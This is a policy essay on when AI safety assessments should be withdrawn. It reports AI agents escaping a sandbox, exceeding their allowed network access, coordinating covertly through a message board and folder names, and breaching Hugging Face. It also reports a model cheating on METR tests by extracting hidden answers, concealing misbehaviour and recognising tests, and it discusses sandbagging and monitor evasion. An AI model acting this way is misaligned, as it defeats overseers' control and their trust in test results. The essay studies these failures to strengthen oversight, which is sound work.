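| Signs that the model recognised or gamed the test | The score may not reflect what the model does in ordinary use | Report results with and without the affected runs; withdraw the score if the conclusion depends on the choice |
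| Incomplete logs | The missing runs may be the harmful ones | Limit the finding to recorded runs until another source accounts for the gap |
| Restriction on access | The assessor can't confirm or update the result | Name the affected claims and the date; let them lapse if access doesn't return |
| False statement by management | Other answers from the same people may be false | Recheck everything that depends on their word; if they lied, withdraw whatever lacks independent support |
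| Capability gain that defeats an argument from inability | Weakness no longer protects anyone | Withdraw the conclusion for the new model, even without an incident, until tests show that safeguards hold |

Most of these responses affect one finding and leave the rest of the report in place. A developer may be tempted to do less, by repairing the fault and then relying on the old evidence as if it were valid again. OpenAI did this in July, days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

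### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran its cyber tests with some safeguards off, so much of the protection had to come from the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in which each agent worked. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

The technical report OpenAI published the same day describes how the isolation failed. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal service that was connected to the internet. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way to make Artifactory fetch pages for them, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

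Artifactory failed under load on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI closed the vulnerabilities it knew about, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a vulnerability OpenAI hadn't known about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

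The claim that the sandbox was isolated was presumably wrong from the start, since the vulnerabilities already existed when OpenAI validated it. Someone at OpenAI had evidence against the claim by late May, eight weeks before the company began to contain the agents on 20 July. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

The early July repairs removed particular faults but did not restore the evidence for isolation, because the agents had just shown they could find faults OpenAI didn't know about. Before resuming, OpenAI needed new evidence, such as a failed escape attempt by agents at least as capable. It has since begun to gather some. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet from inside the sandboxes. The company also trains frontier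 models without live internet access and no longer relies on sandboxing alone.

The incident also made the scores from these tests less reliable. ExploitGym is supposed to measure what an agent can do on its own, but these agents shared discoveries, and many looked up answers. Some tasks may be less affected than others, because 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An assessor might be able to keep some results from the other 700 after checking whether the agents had help with them.

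Evidence about OpenAI's public products was less affected because the agents ran without those products' safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A June test of ChatGPT's safeguards could therefore still be relied on, unless its conclusions depended on the sandbox being sealed.

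OpenAI also replayed the recorded incident through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The replay is a useful regression test, but it probably overstates how well the system would detect a different kind of attack, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour.

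### What the companies paused and resumed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access for agents in the affected research environment. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the family of models most responsible had been shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version. Withdrawing reliance on a result can fail in the same way if nobody has a complete list of where the result, or the model, is in use.

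OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It resumed other work one workload at a time as each met stricter requirements, and gave priority to safety research. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Restarting work in stages is sensible after an incident like this, because evidence that one environment is secure may not apply to another.

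The same post describes how OpenAI responded to a capability gain. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It already required monitoring whenever a model of this class used tools in training or tests, and it extended this to all of Astra's tool use without waiting for Astra to cause an incident. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

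OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report linking the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

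Anthropic had its own cases of Claude models leaving test environments. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that the company says the delay was unrelated to any security incident. If so, the delay is not evidence of whether Anthropic still trusts its earlier results.

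Both companies also built tools to stop a dangerous run sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool automatically pauses a run if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and that Anthropic has built something similar. But according to OpenAI's own posts, staff are "expected" to pause the activity if they can't establish in that time that the alert is false, and fully automatic shutdown is a goal for severe cases. An assessor would have to check that staff actually pause the activity when they should, especially after the decision of 27 June.

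OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded to a gap in its tests. While employees were trying out a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. The old tests remained useful for the failures they covered, but OpenAI could no longer treat passing them as sufficient for giving employees the model.

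### Gamed and faulty tests

In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats the cheating:

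| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice.

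METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. METR could therefore keep its conclusion after losing one measurement, but the conclusion then depended more on OpenAI, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may have cheated on other benchmarks too.

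In February, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that measures whether a model can fix real software faults. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in frontier models' training data.

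The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, and the flawed ones OpenAI found make up at least 16% of the total. The 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems on which models did badly. If the flawed tests reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%.

Flawed tests make models look less capable than they are, while exposure to the test problems during training makes them look more capable. The tests were probably flawed from the start, but exposure grew as newer models trained on more of the material, so it affects later results more. A large gap between two early models may still be informative, but a two-point gap between two recent ones is not. A developer shouldn't use such scores to argue that a model is too weak to need a safeguard.

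### Safety cases and the observations that defeat them

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to older safety-critical industries. A safety case can make it easier to withdraw reliance on earlier results because it connects each conclusion to the claims and evidence that support it. If a piece of evidence fails, an assessor can follow these connections to see which claims and conclusions are now in doubt.

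On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

Several of the practices in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* could serve as the basis for observations that would defeat a safety case, named in advance:

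- **Claim: agents can't reach the internet.** OpenAI wants versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox. Any successful escape would defeat the claim.
- **Claim: the monitor would catch an attempt in time to stop it.** The proposal includes live monitoring and automatic pauses. Too many missed seeds, or a pause that comes after the harm, would defeat the claim.
- **Claim: the tests reflect ordinary behaviour.** OpenAI proposes tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Crossing a threshold would defeat the claim.
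- **Claim: the records are complete.** The proposal recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. An unexplained gap between the transcripts and the computing bill would defeat the claim.

The company has to set the thresholds, and decide who acts on them, before the run begins. By the time a model crosses one, staff will have put weeks of work and a lot of computing into the run, and will be tempted to find a reason why this case doesn't count. If OpenAI had written in April that any unauthorised internet access invalidates the claim of isolation, the team that saw such access in May wouldn't have had to judge how serious it was. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

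A list written in advance will miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents, for example, passed notes through folder names, which few people would have thought to include. A broad description of the forbidden result, such as "any communication between agents that should be isolated", would have covered this, so it is safer than a list of methods. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a safety case for a deployed model would need its own list.

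An argument that a model is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe fails when capability results no longer support it. In safety-case sketches from 2024, Anthropic imagined a model that its developers could no longer prove incapable of causing a catastrophe. The developers also couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately doing badly on capability tests, so a reassuring score would not have been enough to restore the argument.

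On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a shared trigger that would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing set capability thresholds. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that TechCrunch raised two difficulties. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. If only the developer can tell whether a threshold has been reached, the developer would in effect decide when to withdraw reliance on earlier results.

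### A worked timeline

On 31 March an assessor publishes a report on the imaginary company with four findings:

- **Coverage:** the monitor receives every agent session.
- **Response:** staff handled all 60 sampled alerts correctly, so the deviation rate is below 4.9%.
- **Detection:** the monitor caught all 299 seeds, so its miss rate for violations like them is below 1%.
- **Overall:** the monitoring misses fewer than 5% of such violations.

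On 20 April, the company raises the monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms and informs the assessor. The detection result expires because of this change, so the assessor runs the stored seeds again. The monitor misses six, which gives a best estimate of 2% for the miss rate and an upper limit of about 4%. The assessor publishes the new figure with its date. The overall finding still stands, but by a smaller margin, and the other two results are unaffected.

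On 9 June, a customer reports that an agent used a stolen password to read its database. The monitor raised no alert, and the assessor doesn't yet know whether it missed the session or never received it. That day, the company tells users not to rely on the coverage, detection or overall findings until the investigation is complete. The response finding stands because staff had no alert to handle.

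**16 June.** The agent turns out to have used a tool that nobody had connected to the monitor. Computing bills show that the tool has handled 8% of sessions since 2 February, so the coverage finding was wrong when the assessor issued it. If violations are equally common with and without the tool, the upper limit on the overall miss rate is now:

8% + (92% × 4%) ≈ 11.7%

Even with the March figure for detection, it would have been about 8.9%. The assessor therefore withdraws the overall finding from 31 March onwards and advises customers to check what the agents have done since then. The assessor restores the detection finding for sessions that reach the monitor.

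On 30 June, the company connects the tool. To bring the overall limit back under 5%, the assessor needs to show that the monitor misses no more than about 16% of violations committed through the tool. Seventeen new seeds without a miss are enough to show this. Combining two 95% limits in this way gives at least 90% confidence in the total. The company's assurance that it has connected the tool wouldn't be enough without this test, which is quite small.

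If the company had introduced the tool on 15 May, the March report would have been correct until then, and customers could have limited their search to the weeks after that date. If the billing records no longer existed, the assessor couldn't have dated the gap and would have had to withdraw the coverage finding for the whole period because it couldn't be checked.

### Does frequent withdrawal make reports worthless?

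A customer who signs a one-year contract has little use for a safety report that lapses after three weeks. If withdrawal notices arrive every month, readers may also start to ignore them, as analysts do with a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

Withdrawing only the affected findings solves much of this problem. In the timeline, the response finding remained valid after every event, and the detection finding needed only one new figure and a temporary suspension. Brundage and colleagues suggest scheduling assessments by how fast things change, with occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, continuous automated checks of fast-changing ones such as configuration, and extra reviews after major changes or incidents. A customer could then rely on the governance review for a year and look up the latest detection figure when needed.

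Writing about the corrections that followed the attack, Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves what the organisations knew, what changed and why, and that changing the claims silently would be the real failure. This seems right, because an uncorrected report is worth more than a corrected one only if it never needed correcting, and readers can't tell whether it did.

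If a headline conclusion such as "the risk is low" depends on a model that will be replaced within weeks, the assessor should put the expiry condition next to the conclusion, not in an appendix.

### Does it punish disclosure?

If a company would lose its favourable assessment by reporting an incident but keep it by saying nothing, it would have a reason to hide incidents, and assessors would have less evidence than before.

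In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected cases in which the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and had shared them with METR. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which may complicate METR's reassurance. A reported incident is evidence both that the company detects some problems and that its model causes them. If an assessor treated many reports as a sign of good monitoring and few reports as a sign of good behaviour, no number of incidents could count against the company. Seeded tests help because they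 measure detection separately from the model's behaviour.

An assessor can also make concealment more costly than disclosure. When a company promptly reports an incident, the assessor withdraws only the findings that it affects. When an outsider discovers an incident that the company knew about, the assessor also withdraws everything that depends on the company's word. If narrow withdrawal costs the company c, wide withdrawal costs C and the chance of discovery is p, disclosure is the cheaper choice when:

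c < p × C

If outsiders would discover only one hidden incident in five, disclosure is in the company's interest only if it would lose more than five times as much from the wide withdrawal as from the narrow one. Assessors who can see internal records are more likely to discover hidden incidents, so they strengthen the incentive to disclose without harsher penalties.

Pausing also puts a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. OpenAI cited this disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious company wouldn't lose ground.

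### Who can compel a withdrawal?

No authority appears to have clear power to make an outside AI assessor withdraw a report. Assessors can correct their own work, as METR did with its account of Anthropic's survey, but their contracts may restrict this. In the Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood that OpenAI would use its review only to protect confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. It still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If such a right also covers later statements, a developer could block a notice of withdrawal.

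A short contract clause could let the assessor announce at any time, without the developer's approval and without giving details, that it no longer stands by a named conclusion. Auditors can already do something similar when a client refuses to cooperate. The developer would also have to promise to report events that might justify a withdrawal, such as a change to a monitor, because the assessor won't otherwise hear about them after its work ends.

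Developers have some duties to update their own reports. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI also committed to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Models change far more often than every six months, so the duty to revise after a change matters more than the fixed schedule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers released models and covers internal models only in some cases, although the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal.

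Governments can put pressure on developers more easily than on assessors. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Either law could lead a company to stop citing an assessment, but neither requires the assessor to tell readers that its conclusion no longer holds.

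US federal law has no equivalent of the PCAOB for AI. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements. In June the Institute for Security and Technology had criticised OpenAI's proposed framework for being much vaguer about measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions than about the rest, and noted that most of what the system needs doesn't exist yet.

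Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The threat of revocation would give auditors a strong reason to correct their mistakes. But the hospital would not learn from a revocation alone that the March report was wrong, so the body would also need the power to order a notice to everyone still relying on the report.
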